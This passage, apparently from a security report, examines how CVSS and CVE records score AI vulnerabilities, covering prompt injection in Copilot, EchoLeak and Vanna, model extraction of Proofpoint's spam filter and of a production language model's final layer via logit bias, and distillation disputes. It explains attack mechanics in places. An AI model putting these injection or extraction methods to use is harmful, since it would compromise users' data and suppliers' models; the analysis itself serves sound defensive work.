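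"Required" covers very different degrees of effort, which version 4.0 separates into Passive and Active. The manager's routine question is Passive, because it is normal use and bypasses no protection. The interaction would be Active if the assistant displayed the Python with a security warning and the manager clicked "run anyway", or if an attacker persuaded the manager to paste in a particular prompt. The Copilot flaw is probably Passive, since Copilot could change the settings without the developer's approval.

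Some assistants act without being asked, for instance by summarising each new email when it arrives. If no user has to start that process, the value is None in both versions.

### Is the attack local or over a network?

The CVSS version 3.1 user guide (FIRST, 2019) reserves the Attack Vector value Network for flaws that an attacker reaches through the product's network connection. A flaw in opening a document is normally Local, even if the document came from a website, because the product would behave the same way if the document came from a USB drive.

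A hostile source file resembles such a document, so Microsoft's choice of Local for the Copilot flaw follows the rule. The rule also explains why Microsoft's title for the record contains "Remote Code Execution" while its description says an attacker can "execute code locally". "Remote" refers to the attacker, who can be anywhere, and "locally" refers to the developer's computer, where the exploit takes place.

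Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, considers this treatment of file-based attacks one of the bigger problems with CVSS version 3. The objection has some force for coding assistants. FIRST scores Network higher because more people can carry out an attack over a network than one that needs physical access. But almost anyone can publish source code containing hostile instructions, and developers routinely download other people's code, so a Local rating makes the pool of possible attackers look much smaller than it is. If Microsoft had chosen Network, the score would have been 8.8.

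Microsoft did use Network for a later flaw in Copilot and Visual Studio Code, CVE-2025-64660. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) reproduces the vector, which requires a low-privilege account and another user's participation and gives a score of 8.0. Microsoft describes the problem as improper access control but doesn't explain how an attack reaches the assistant, so outsiders can't tell whether the two flaws should have different vectors.

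For an assistant that runs on a company's server, Network is usually the natural choice for Attack Vector. Attackers who type questions into a Vanna web application reach it over the network. A supplier who edits a shared online spreadsheet is harder to classify, because the note is in a document but the supplier delivers it over the network to a networked service. The supplier also needs permission to edit the spreadsheet, so an analyst might enter Low for Privileges Required, which gives a score of 8.0 if User Interaction is Required. CVSS 4.0 keeps the rule about malicious documents and doesn't resolve these cases.

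### Is the model, the application or the host the vulnerable system?

The application is usually the best choice for the vulnerable component. FIRST tells analysts to score exploitability relative to the component that has the flaw. In Vanna, the flaw is the unprotected "exec" call, which the developer chose to use to run code from the model, including harmful code.

The choice of vulnerable component affects Scope in CVSS 3.1, which depends on security authorities. FIRST defines a security authority as a mechanism, such as an application, an operating system or a sandbox, that controls access to resources. A file of model weights doesn't control access to anything. If an application loads the weights itself and controls both who can query the model and what the resulting code can access, the model and application are under one authority, and Scope is Unchanged. Scope is less clear when another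 company hosts the model, because that company has its own access controls. Treating the application as the vulnerable component avoids this ambiguity.

An attack that reaches the host, the computer on which the application runs, does not always change Scope. In an example from FIRST's user guide, a malicious document opened in a simple PDF reader compromises other files on the same operating system. Scope is Unchanged because the reader has no access controls of its own. Vanna without a sandbox is similar. By contrast, FIRST counts an escape from a virtual machine to its host as a Scope change, because the virtual machine and the host each have their own authority.

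If Vanna's developer added a sandbox and an attacker found a way out of it, Scope would be Changed. With the other values as Huntr entered them, the equations give 1.08 × (6.048 + 3.887) = 10.73, which CVSS caps at 10.0. The sandbox escape would therefore score higher than the original flaw, where there was no sandbox. The two scores are for different flaws, so a buyer who compared products by their highest CVSS score would draw the wrong conclusion.

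The Stack's *CVSS 10 bug in LLM-to-SQL library highlights prompt injection risks* gives the Vanna flaw a score of 10. A 10 in CVSS 3.1 requires Scope to be Changed, and neither of Vanna's records has that value.

An analyst could instead treat the spreadsheet assistant as having two vulnerabilities, one that lets the supplier's note steer the model and another that lets the model's code run unchecked. FIRST allows a combined score for such a chain, which uses the exploitability of the easier flaw and the impact of the more harmful one. In FIRST's example, flaws that score 6.3 and 7.8 combine into 8.8. For the assistant, the combined score is the same as the score for the whole attack treated as one flaw, so splitting it would only add a record.

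CVSS 4.0 has no Scope metric, so a sandbox escape no longer switches the calculation to a different equation. Analysts still have to decide where the vulnerable system ends. Fluid Attacks assigned all the harm from Vanna's flaw to the vulnerable system and none to subsequent systems. An analyst who treated the company's database server as a separate system could also score harm to subsequent systems. The vector shows this choice, but FIRST's definitions don't specify where to draw the boundary around a product that combines a model, a library and a server.

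### Two scores for EchoLeak

Aim Labs, a security research group, named CVE-2025-32711 EchoLeak. The flaw is in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Microsoft describes the flaw as AI command injection that lets an outsider obtain information over a network. It involves data theft, not code execution, but it is a useful comparison because its record at GCVE (2025) contains two complete vectors from different scorers.

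Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 and NVD scored it 7.5. They agreed that the attack works over a network, has low complexity, needs neither an account nor a victim's participation, and does High harm to confidentiality. They differed on two metrics, and the effect of each can be calculated.

| Scope | Integrity | Base score | Who published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 7.5 | NVD |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 | Nobody |
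| Changed | None | 8.6 | Nobody |
| Changed | Low | 9.3 | Microsoft |

Neither scorer explains its choices in the record. Microsoft has the better case on Scope. Unlike GLPI's database, a company's mailboxes serve other programs and have their own access controls, so an attacker who uses Copilot to read them has probably crossed into another authority. NVD could answer that Copilot and the mailboxes belong to one Microsoft 365 environment. NVD's integrity rating of None fits the public description better, since Microsoft mentions only disclosure. Combining Microsoft's Scope rating with NVD's integrity rating gives 8.6, a score that neither organisation gave.

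Microsoft and NVD both set User Interaction to None, which is also open to question. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* quotes a social media post saying that the hostile email sits unread until someone asks Copilot a routine question, and Copilot then retrieves it. A social media post is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, CVSS 3.1's wording points to Required. Microsoft's score would then fall to 8.2 and NVD's to 6.5, which is Medium. The case for None is that the victim never opens the email and can't avoid the attack by being careful. CVSS 4.0's Passive value would reflect that while still recording that the user plays a part.

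CISA also changed its assessment. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that CISA first rated the technical impact as "partial" on 11 June 2025, but the current record lists it as "total", with a decision date of 14 June.

LangChain's serialization flaw produced a similar split. GitHub scored it 9.3, while the vector in NVD's *CVE-2025-68664*, from January 2026, gives 8.2. The two differ only on the Scope metric. NVD's choice seems stronger, because the secrets an application can read are normally under the same authority as the application. An attacker might use a stolen key against another service, but analysts should count only outcomes they are confident of. In FIRST's example, a server that reveals an administrator's password scores 7.5 for the disclosure alone, because the analyst doesn't know whether the attacker can reach anywhere to use the password.

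In both cases the supplier's or GitHub's score is Critical and NVD's is High. A company that must repair Critical flaws within a few days would have that deadline only under the higher score. Two cases are too few to show that NVD generally scores AI flaws lower, but a team should still compare the vectors before choosing a score, since the disagreement may concern a metric that the team can check for its own installation.

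Copies of records can hide such differences. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025), which describes another data leak, gives a base score of 7.5 and a vector that rates integrity impact as None, but elsewhere lists it as Low. It also gives a score of 7.1 after adjusting for the lack of exploit code and the availability of a fix. This adjustment multiplies the base score by 0.91 and 0.95, which turns 7.5 into 6.5 but 8.2 into 7.1. The page therefore seems to mix two assessments, with base scores of 7.5 and 8.2.

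Vanna's duplicate records also give very different estimates of the chance of attack. The EPSS estimate in GCVE (2024)'s entry for CVE-2024-5565 was 15.2% on 24 September 2026, while the one in GCVE (2024)'s entry for CVE-2024-5826 was 0.9% on 8 November. The different dates may explain some of the gap, but both records describe the same weakness. A team that tracked only the second record would see a more severe flaw with a much lower chance of attack than a team that tracked only the first.

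### Scoring a library that is meant to run generated code

Python's "exec" function runs any code it receives, which is not a vulnerability in itself. Developers of a library that runs model-written code could defend it the same way, so the severity score should depend on what they offer users. The Vanna library is expected to produce a chart, so if a question makes it read files on the server instead, it has done something its developer did not intend to allow, and a high score is reasonable. The same applies if a component meant to do arithmetic can be made to read files.

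If a library's developers offer to run code in isolation, the flaw to score is an escape from that isolation. If they offer only to run whatever code the library receives, and clearly warn that outsiders must not influence that code, the library works as described. The vulnerability is then in any application that connects the library to a public chatbot without protection, and the analyst can score it based on that application's actual permissions.

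A supplier's warning does not always shift responsibility to the people who deploy the software. FIRST tells analysts to ignore unreasonable configurations, such as a non-default setting that the supplier explicitly tells people not to use. Vanna's charts are on by default, so a hardening guide doesn't make the vulnerable configuration unreasonable. If the maintainer switched charts off by default and warned against enabling them for untrusted users, an analyst would have better grounds for a lower score or none.

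The danger also depends on where a library runs. JFrog notes that developers can use Vanna in notebooks, web servers and Slack bots. A data analyst who runs it in a private notebook can already execute any Python on that computer. FIRST counts only an increase in access, so an attack by that analyst scores 0. On a public web server, the same code can give a stranger control. A base score assumes the reasonable worst case across deployments, so 9.8 suits the library even though it overstates the danger to many of its users.

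CVSS's environmental metrics let each organisation adjust a score for its own installation. Suppose a company runs Vanna in an isolated container that holds nothing valuable, and rates the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as Low. The impact subscore becomes 3.373, and Huntr's score of 9.8 falls to 7.3. If users must also log in, the score is 6.3. The company must calculate this itself, because the vulnerability record can't include how the company installed the library.

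### Does a model update count as a fix?

Updating the model rarely fixes a flaw of this kind completely. A retrained model may refuse the prompt that JFrog used, but Vanna would still run whatever code the model wrote in response to the next one. A complete fix would keep the application safe even if the model produced harmful code, as running the code in a sound sandbox does. JFrog warns developers against relying on instructions in the prompt and recommends measures such as sandboxing and checks on the output.

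The repair to LangChain's serialization also works regardless of who wrote the data or how cleverly they wrote it, as long as the functions escape the "lc" key correctly.

CVSS 3.1 has an optional metric, Remediation Level, that describes what kind of fix is available. "Official Fix" means a complete solution from the supplier, either a patch or an upgrade, while "Temporary Fix" covers official but temporary measures, including a supplier's workarounds. For output injection, a model update fits "Temporary Fix" better, as does Vanna's hardening guide. The choice barely affects the score, since an official fix lowers 9.8 to 9.4 and a temporary one lowers it to 9.5 if nothing else changes. The base score stays at 9.8 either way. The label has more influence on people, because an administrator who reads "Official Fix" will probably install the update and close the case.

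Model updates also make it hard to record which versions of an application are vulnerable. The company that hosts the model may replace it without any change to the application's code, so a single version of the application can become easier or harder to attack. A list of affected application versions can't show this change. If the developer adds a sandbox, the record can list the first protected version, and that version stays protected when the model changes.

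Replacing a model's weights can completely fix a flaw in the weights themselves, such as a backdoor introduced through training data. Microsoft entered "Official Fix" in the vectors for the Copilot flaw and EchoLeak, but the records don't show whether it changed the model, a filter or the application around them.

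## How is model extraction recorded and scored?

Few CVE records concern model extraction. The clearest one, CVE-2019-20634, covers a spam filter that leaked its scores through email headers. Its CVSS score is 3.7 (Low), though NVD originally scored it 9.1 (Critical). Suppliers of large language models mostly handle extraction outside the CVE system. They change what their interfaces return and block accounts that break their terms, and in 2026 they took their complaints to the US government.

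### Copying a spam filter from its own headers

Proofpoint Email Protection filters a company's incoming mail. One of its engines, MLX, gave each message several numerical scores, and the product wrote them into the message's headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) contains code that collects these scores and builds a "copy-cat model" from them. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* identifies the researchers as members of the security firm Silent Break Security and classifies the case as an exercise.

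MITRE describes the steps in an ATLAS case study. The researchers sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores it returned. One score, "mlxlogscore", usually ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer messages. They trained a small neural network to predict that score from the words in an email. They could then test wording on this copy, on their own computer, without sending anything to Proofpoint. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" scored well, while "software", "99" and "unsub" scored badly. The researchers used these results to write malicious emails that got favourable scores from the real filter.

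An outsider doesn't normally see the headers on someone else's mail, but Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) indicates that bounce messages could expose the scores. If someone writes to an address that doesn't exist, the customer's own mail server may return a bounce message, which can include the header with the scores.

Proofpoint accepted that every version of the product was affected but disputed how much the attack achieved. It described mlxlogscore as an interim value that the product does not use directly to block spam. It also said that most customers run a second engine, which updates its model in real time and separately for each recipient, so a copy made from a batch of old scores would not work against that engine. MLX itself looks only for spam, not viruses.

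These points weaken MITRE's statement that the researchers bypassed the filter, but the copying is not in dispute. A good interim score does not guarantee that an email reaches an inbox, and MITRE's steps include no count of emails that did.

Proofpoint offered two settings as remedies. Customers can make the product check that a recipient exists before it passes a message on, which prevents the bounces. They can also stop the product from adding the header, which Proofpoint says has no effect on filtering.

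### From Critical to Low in five weeks

MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* is the official record. The tracking site CVEFeed also has a page titled *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), and its change history shows how the assessment developed.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 30 March 2020 | MITRE, acting as the CNA, publishes the record with "n/a" for the product and the weakness class |
| 2 April 2020 | NVD adds the product name, the class CWE-20 and a vector that works out at 9.1 |
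| 24 April 2020 | The record gains a link to Proofpoint's response |
| 5 May 2020 | NVD replaces its vector with one that scores 3.7 |
| 21 July 2021 | NVD changes the class to CWE-697 |
| 19 August 2024 | MITRE adds the 3.7 vector to its own record |

In its first vector, NVD rated the attack as easy and the harm to both confidentiality and integrity as High. In its second, it rated the attack as difficult, with Low harm to confidentiality and no harm to integrity. Proofpoint published the same values as the second vector under the heading "Revised CVSS Score", so NVD probably adopted the supplier's assessment, though the history doesn't include a reason for the change.

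The entry for affected versions is also odd. MITRE described the flaw as present "through 2019-09-08", and NVD copied that date into the version-number field. The researchers' code appeared on GitHub early on 9 September 2019, so the date probably marks when they went public. It doesn't match any release that fixed the flaw. A scanning tool can't sensibly compare the date with an installed product's version number, and the date contradicts Proofpoint's statement that all versions are affected.

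### Why "incorrect comparison" is the wrong class

NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) still lists CWE-697. MITRE's *Incorrect Comparison* defines this weakness as a faulty comparison between two things in a security-relevant context. For example, a program might check only the first eight characters of a password. Proofpoint's product calculated its scores as intended but showed them to people who should not have seen them, which is not a comparison error.

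CWE-201, which covers including sensitive information in data sent to someone who shouldn't have it, would fit the leak better. The later step, in which favourable words mislead the filter, is closer to CWE-1039, the class for altered inputs that fool automated recognition. Neither entry describes the step between them, in which the filter's model is copied.

CWE-697 would be a poor choice even for a flaw that did involve a comparison. In *CWE-697*, MITRE labels it a "Pillar", the most abstract level in the catalogue, and tells analysts not to use it for real vulnerabilities. The mistake also spreads to other tools. CVEFeed's page for this flaw lists attack patterns that apparently derive from a weakness class, including buffer overflows and blind SQL injection. That list would lead an administrator to look for the wrong problem.

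AVID (2023) took its entry from the ATLAS case study and filed it under "Adversarial Example", although AVID's taxonomy has a subcategory for model theft. That label describes the end of the attack, the misleading emails, so anyone searching AVID for stolen models would miss the entry. The entry has no severity score. ATLAS represents the case best because it records each step separately, including the training of the copy.

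### Calculating 3.7, and three other scores

The first half of the current vector, AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:N, describes a difficult attack over a network that requires no account and no action by another user. The second half, S:U/C:L/I:N/A:N, describes harm that stays within one security authority and consists only of a limited loss of confidentiality.

- ISS = 1 − (0.78 × 1 × 1) = 0.22
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.412
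- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.221
- Base score = Roundup(1.412 + 2.221) = Roundup(3.633) = 3.7

Intruder's *CVE-2019-20634* gives the same sub-scores after rounding, 1.4 and 2.2. Changing the two most debatable judgements produces the following scores.

| Attack Complexity | Confidentiality | Impact | Exploitability | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 1.412 | 2.221 | 3.7 (Low) |
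| Low | Low | 1.412 | 3.887 | 5.3 (Medium) |
| High | High | 3.595 | 2.221 | 5.9 (Medium) |
| Low | High | 3.595 | 3.887 | 7.5 (High) |

The case for high attack complexity rests on three conditions that Proofpoint says the attack needs. The customer's servers must return bounces, the customer must rely on MLX alone, and Proofpoint's spam rules, which it changes every five minutes, must stay the same. FIRST tells analysts to assume a configuration in which the attack works, so the conditions about bounces and MLX should not count. The frequent rule changes are a better reason, but they mainly hinder the last step, getting a malicious email past the filter.

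The vector rates integrity as None, so it leaves out the harm from that last step and counts only the disclosure of the scores. Its high complexity rating, however, reflects the difficulty of the whole attack. Sending emails and reading the bounces is not difficult, so low complexity would be more consistent and would give a score of 5.3. An analyst who wanted to keep high complexity could instead count misleading the filter as a Low loss of integrity, which gives 4.8.

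A Low confidentiality rating is easier to defend. FIRST reserves High for a total loss of confidentiality, or for a partial one with a direct and serious impact, and Pearce and Landers built only an approximate copy of one interim score, not of the whole product. By contrast, three queries reveal all the secret numbers in the lender's logistic regression. If the lender treats those numbers as confidential, 7.5 is a reasonable score for its service. GitHub gave the GLPI flaw the same score, with an identical vector.

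INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) also lists a CVSS version 2.0 score of 4.3, rated Medium. A tool that still sorts by version 2.0 would place this flaw in a higher severity band.

### What the number leaves out

None of these scores depends on the model's value. A spam filter's word preferences and a language model that was very expensive to train can both receive a High rating for confidentiality. This omission is tolerable for most vulnerabilities, because the data at risk belong to the customers who read the record. But the supplier usually bears the loss from extraction, and its customers can't estimate that loss.

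The number and price of the queries are missing too. Someone can copy the lender's model with three requests, but copying a language model's behaviour may take millions. An analyst could rate a very long campaign as high complexity, but the complexity metric has only two values and no threshold for this kind of effort. A supplier setting a query limit needs to know how many queries the attack takes.

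CVSS also has no metric for how good the copy is. Researchers measure this by accuracy, which is how well the copy performs the task, and fidelity, which is how closely it matches the original, including its mistakes. Suppose a spam filter classifies 95 of 100 emails correctly. One copy also gets 95 right but makes its five mistakes on different emails, so it disagrees with the original on ten. Another copy makes the same five mistakes as the original, so it agrees on all 100. The copies are equally accurate, and a rival company could sell either. A spammer would much prefer the second, because an email that fools it will also fool the real filter.

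A copy can be more accurate than the original model but less faithful to it. *Let Them Steal* (2026) cites earlier work in which a copy outperformed the original on some benchmarks, which necessarily made it less faithful on those tests. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) sets a demanding standard for fidelity by requiring the copy to match the original even on inputs designed to cause errors.

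Analysts score only outcomes they are confident of, so they will often score a record about copying for the disclosure alone. For customers, the most serious omission is the copy's use in later attacks. MITRE's *Train Proxy via Replication* describes a copied model as valuable for preparing inputs that evade the original. An attacker can test these inputs on the copy as often as they like without the supplier seeing the attempts.

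### Recovering part of a production language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, March 2024) reports the first extraction of exact parameters from commercial language models. The researchers recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost under $2,000 in queries.

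The earlier layers of a language model turn a prompt into a list of h numbers. The final layer, a matrix W, turns that list into one score for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The attack depends on the vocabulary being much larger than h. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an h between 4,096 and 8,192.

In a toy model with five tokens and h = 2, each answer is a list of five scores, but W can produce only mixtures of the same two lists. Once an attacker has two independent answers, every later answer is a combination of them. The attacker can learn h by collecting answers until new ones are all combinations of earlier ones. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, this happened at 2,048 answers, which is its true width. In practice, rounding errors make the count inexact, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the sharpest drop in a standard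 measure of how much each independent direction contributes.

The same calculation yields W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix, so the attacker learns the final layer up to a change of coordinates but does not learn the other layers.

No production interface returned full lists of scores. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of a few top tokens and let users apply a "logit bias", a number added to the scores of chosen tokens to encourage or forbid them. An attacker can raise an unlikely token until it appears among the top results, read its probability, and calculate its original score. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gives the full list. The most efficient method needed about one query for every four tokens. Finding the width of a model with h = 2,048 takes slightly more than 2,048 prompts and the scores of as many tokens for each, or roughly a million queries (2,048 × 2,048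 ÷ 4).

The disclosure followed the usual pattern for software. According to the researchers' online account, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they built a working attack in November 2023 and notified the affected providers in December. They had OpenAI's permission to test its models and deleted the data afterwards. Google changed its interface after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted queries that combine logit bias with log probabilities, which makes the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

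The account includes no CVE identifier, so the providers probably made these fixes without one. The current CVE rules would still allow that for a flaw the providers judged minor. The researchers saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing the layer.

A record would have been easy to score, though. The attack works over a network, is repeatable and reveals a limited amount of confidential information. It would score 5.3 if an account that anyone can open does not count as a privilege, and 4.3 if it does. The score would be the same whether the layer cost $20 or $2,000 to recover.

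Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method past a single layer, and papers from 2026 still cite their work as the example of partial extraction from production models. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) notes that common interfaces return at most 20 output probabilities. That cap alone would not have stopped the 2024 attack, which needed only a few probabilities per query, so the restriction on combining settings matters more.

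Newer attacks mostly copy a model's behaviour. Some choose the most informative queries so that they need fewer, and others try to preserve the original model's safety training as well as its abilities. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) lists query sources ranging from random words to text derived from Wikipedia, and treats detection as traffic monitoring.

### How companies and governments handle distillation disputes

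The public disputes are about large-scale copying of models' behaviour. Just Security, a law and policy journal, traces them to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

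In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using its Claude models in this way. Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily produce.

Anthropic later accused operators linked to Alibaba of an even larger campaign. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes the Chinese industry researcher Tian Feng, who calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September.

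Suppliers rely first on their contracts. Their terms of use restrict who may use a model and for what, which gives them grounds to close an account. But bans have limited effect. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory published on 8 September, describes a grey market of intermediaries, or "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. If a supplier blocks one route, the software automatically switches to another. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points to an even harder problem, the purchase of other people's conversations with a model. The buyer sends no queries, so the supplier has no buyer's account to close.

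The three agencies treat distillation as a campaign by particular organisations. They named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three that Anthropic had accused in February. They recommended that US suppliers watch for suspicious accounts and usage, share information with one another, and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers. CISA sponsors the CVE Program, but none of the advisory's three immediate actions involves an identifier or a patch.

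Altered answers could harm honest users. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that when suppliers are highly confident a request is malicious, the agencies want them to alter the answer without telling the user. An honest customer whom the supplier misidentifies would get worse answers and have no reason to complain. The agencies also say that the Chinese companies already test answers for signs of such countermeasures, so those companies might be more likely than honest customers to notice altered answers.

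The agencies say in the advisory that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until that September. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so the agencies may have been careless with dates, but the advisory's list is weak evidence by itself.

It is also uncertain how much distillation helps. In 2024, the researchers who recovered OpenAI's final layer thought that distilling a model generally cost no less than training one. The agencies now say that distillation greatly shortens development and reduces its cost. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published accusations do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns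 to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as suppliers get better at detecting the practice.

The dispute has since become diplomatic. TechRadar reports that a State Department cable asked US diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, and that the Chinese embassy had denied earlier accusations. China has warned of countermeasures if the US tries to constrain Chinese models. In the US, Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that Washington calls it fair use when American companies train on the world's writing, but an attack when Chinese companies train on American models' answers. A CVE record can't settle that disagreement, because the disagreement is about who may use the answers.

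### Is extraction normal use or a fixable flaw?

Either description can be right, depending on what information the service reveals and whether the supplier could withhold it and still provide the service.

| What the service reveals | What the supplier can change | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint's spam scores in headers | Stop adding the header | A view of the scores in other systems |
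| Token probabilities combined with logit bias | Forbid the combination, or replace the bias with a list of banned tokens | Some control over the model's wording |
| The lender's exact probabilities | Round them, or return only a decision | Precise estimates |
| A chatbot's written answers | Limit or degrade them | The service itself, if the change applies to everyone |

The argument that model extraction is normal use is strongest when it relies on written answers. Customers pay for these answers, each request looks legitimate, and the objection is to what someone does with the answers afterwards. NVIDIA's general position, that the model is only performing inference as designed, fits this case well. A vulnerability record would have to name the entire service as the flaw, and it would give customers no action to take.

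Proofpoint's header, by contrast, sent scores to strangers unnecessarily, and customers can now remove them. A record is also compatible with NVIDIA's position, because NVIDIA holds the application responsible for overly detailed outputs, and CVE-2019-20634 names Proofpoint's product. Although the record has the wrong class and a doubtful score, it is useful because it links to Proofpoint's advice, which customers can follow to stop the leak.

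The combination of logit bias and probabilities also looks like a flaw. A small design decision made the attack possible at some providers and not at others, and the researchers proposed a complete fix, which was to replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens. Google and OpenAI instead chose a measure that only made the attack more expensive, but the flaw could still receive an identifier because the CVE rules don't require a complete fix before a CNA assigns one. Other settings might leak similar information, but ordinary software also often has several similar flaws that developers find one at a time.

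*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports on a July 2022 workshop whose participants found it hard to tell attacks from ordinary behaviour. One of their examples is a person whose sunglasses happen to confuse facial recognition. Most participants saw no need at that time to amend anti-hacking laws for attacks on AI. They met before the distillation disputes began, so their view is weak evidence about what the law should be now.

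Hidden reasoning is a harder case. Some suppliers show customers only a model's final answer and keep its reasoning private, and the agencies list extracting this reasoning among the copiers' advanced tactics. If a bug in the interface returned the private text, a CNA could treat it like Proofpoint's header. If a cleverly worded question led the model to write out similar reasoning in its answer, the supplier would lose much the same information but might have no specific defect to repair.

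## Can CVSS tell one attack on a model from another?

CVSS separates attacks on models by the kind of harm they do and, roughly, by how difficult they are. It often gives the same score to attacks that cause the same harm in very different ways. A flaw in something many products share, such as a training method, is harder to score because the worst case depends on the product. Some researchers' evidence supports a narrower criticism of CVSS than their conclusion that it doesn't suit machine learning.

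### How gradient descent scored 10.0

CERT/CC's note VU#425163 covers every classifier trained by gradient descent. Spring and colleagues gave the note a trial score under CVSS 3.1 while considering whether it should get an identifier. For each metric, they imagined a plausible system in which an attacker forces a wrong answer.

| Metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | In some systems an attacker can force the error remotely |
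| Attack Complexity | Low | The attacker can automate the attack |
| Privileges Required | None | Anyone can submit an input |
| User Interaction | None | Nobody else has to do anything |
| Scope | Changed | A misled model changes how the car or robot around it behaves |
| Confidentiality | None | The researchers left it out |
| Integrity | High | A forced wrong answer is a failure of integrity |
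| Availability | High | A misled driving system could crash the car |

The equations for a changed scope then give the maximum score.

- ISS = 1 − (1 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 0.806
- Impact = 7.52 × (0.806 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.806 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 5.758
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
- Base score = 1.08 × (5.758 + 3.887) = 10.42, which CVSS caps at 10.0

Scope is the most doubtful value. Under FIRST's definition, a model inside a car's software has no access controls of its own, so an analyst could choose Unchanged. The score would then be 9.1, which is still Critical.

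### Why the worst case has no limit

FIRST asks analysts to score a reasonable worst case. That is manageable for GLPI, which is one program with one job. But developers use gradient descent to train models for photo albums and driving systems alike, so an analyst can always look for a more dangerous product. Spring and colleagues found it difficult to say what "reasonable" means for an algorithm with so many uses.

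The following scores are for the same attack on different products. In each, Attack Complexity is Low, and Privileges Required, User Interaction and Confidentiality are None.

| Product | Attack Vector | Scope | Integrity | Availability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online album that sorts holiday photos | Network | Unchanged | Low | None | 5.3 |
| Online filter that blocks illegal images | Network | Unchanged | High | None | 7.5 |
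| Driving system misled by markings on the road | Adjacent | Changed | High | High | 9.3 |
| The researchers' general case | Network | Changed | High | High | 10.0 |

The last row combines the network access of an online service with the impact of a car crash. But an attacker who has to paint markings on a road can't do so over a network. CVSS has no good Attack Vector value for this attack, either. Adjacent is meant for short-range connections such as Bluetooth, and Physical for touching the vulnerable component itself. Choosing Physical would lower the driving system's score by about two points, from Critical to High.

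A trained model has fewer uses than a training method, but the problem remains. The same image detector might count shoppers in one building and guard the entrance to another. Spring and colleagues therefore expected most flaws in trained models to score above 9.0, and warned that an influx of Critical reports would cause friction for the teams that receive them. If nearly every flaw is Critical, the score no longer helps a team decide which to handle first.

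The researchers thought the score of 10.0 was probably unreasonable, or at least out of line with the scores of other vulnerabilities. They couldn't tell whether the flaw was unusually bad or CVSS was unsuited to it. They suspected the latter, because people had already complained that CVSS works poorly for industrial control systems, medical devices and robots. They suggested that SSVC, which Spring had helped to design, would adapt more easily.

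Those complaints also weaken the case that machine learning is special, and the researchers conceded that it may fare no worse under CVSS than medical devices do. Ordinary software libraries have the same difficulty. FIRST advises scoring a library for its reasonable worst-case use, then calculating a new score for each product that contains it. Makers of photo albums and cars could do the same for a shared model. Their customers usually couldn't, because suppliers rarely reveal which model or algorithm a product uses.

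### Fifty-six attacks scored by language models

In December 2024, Mansour Bahar and Wazan made an early attempt to test CVSS on many attacks at once. For *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, they collected 56 published attacks on language models, eight of each of seven types. The types were prompt injection, evasion (altering text so that a model misclassifies it), model extraction, model inference (finding out whether a text was in the training data), poisoning of training data, white-box jailbreaks and black-box jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are attempts to get past a model's safety training, and they are white-box if the attacker has the model's weights or black-box if the attacker can only send prompts.

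Three AI systems, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI, rated every attack under four scoring methods: CVSS 3.1, SSVC, OWASP's Risk Rating (which combines 15 factors) and DREAD (an older Microsoft method that averages five). The researchers reviewed the systems' reasoning, questioned them about apparent mistakes and averaged the results for each method.

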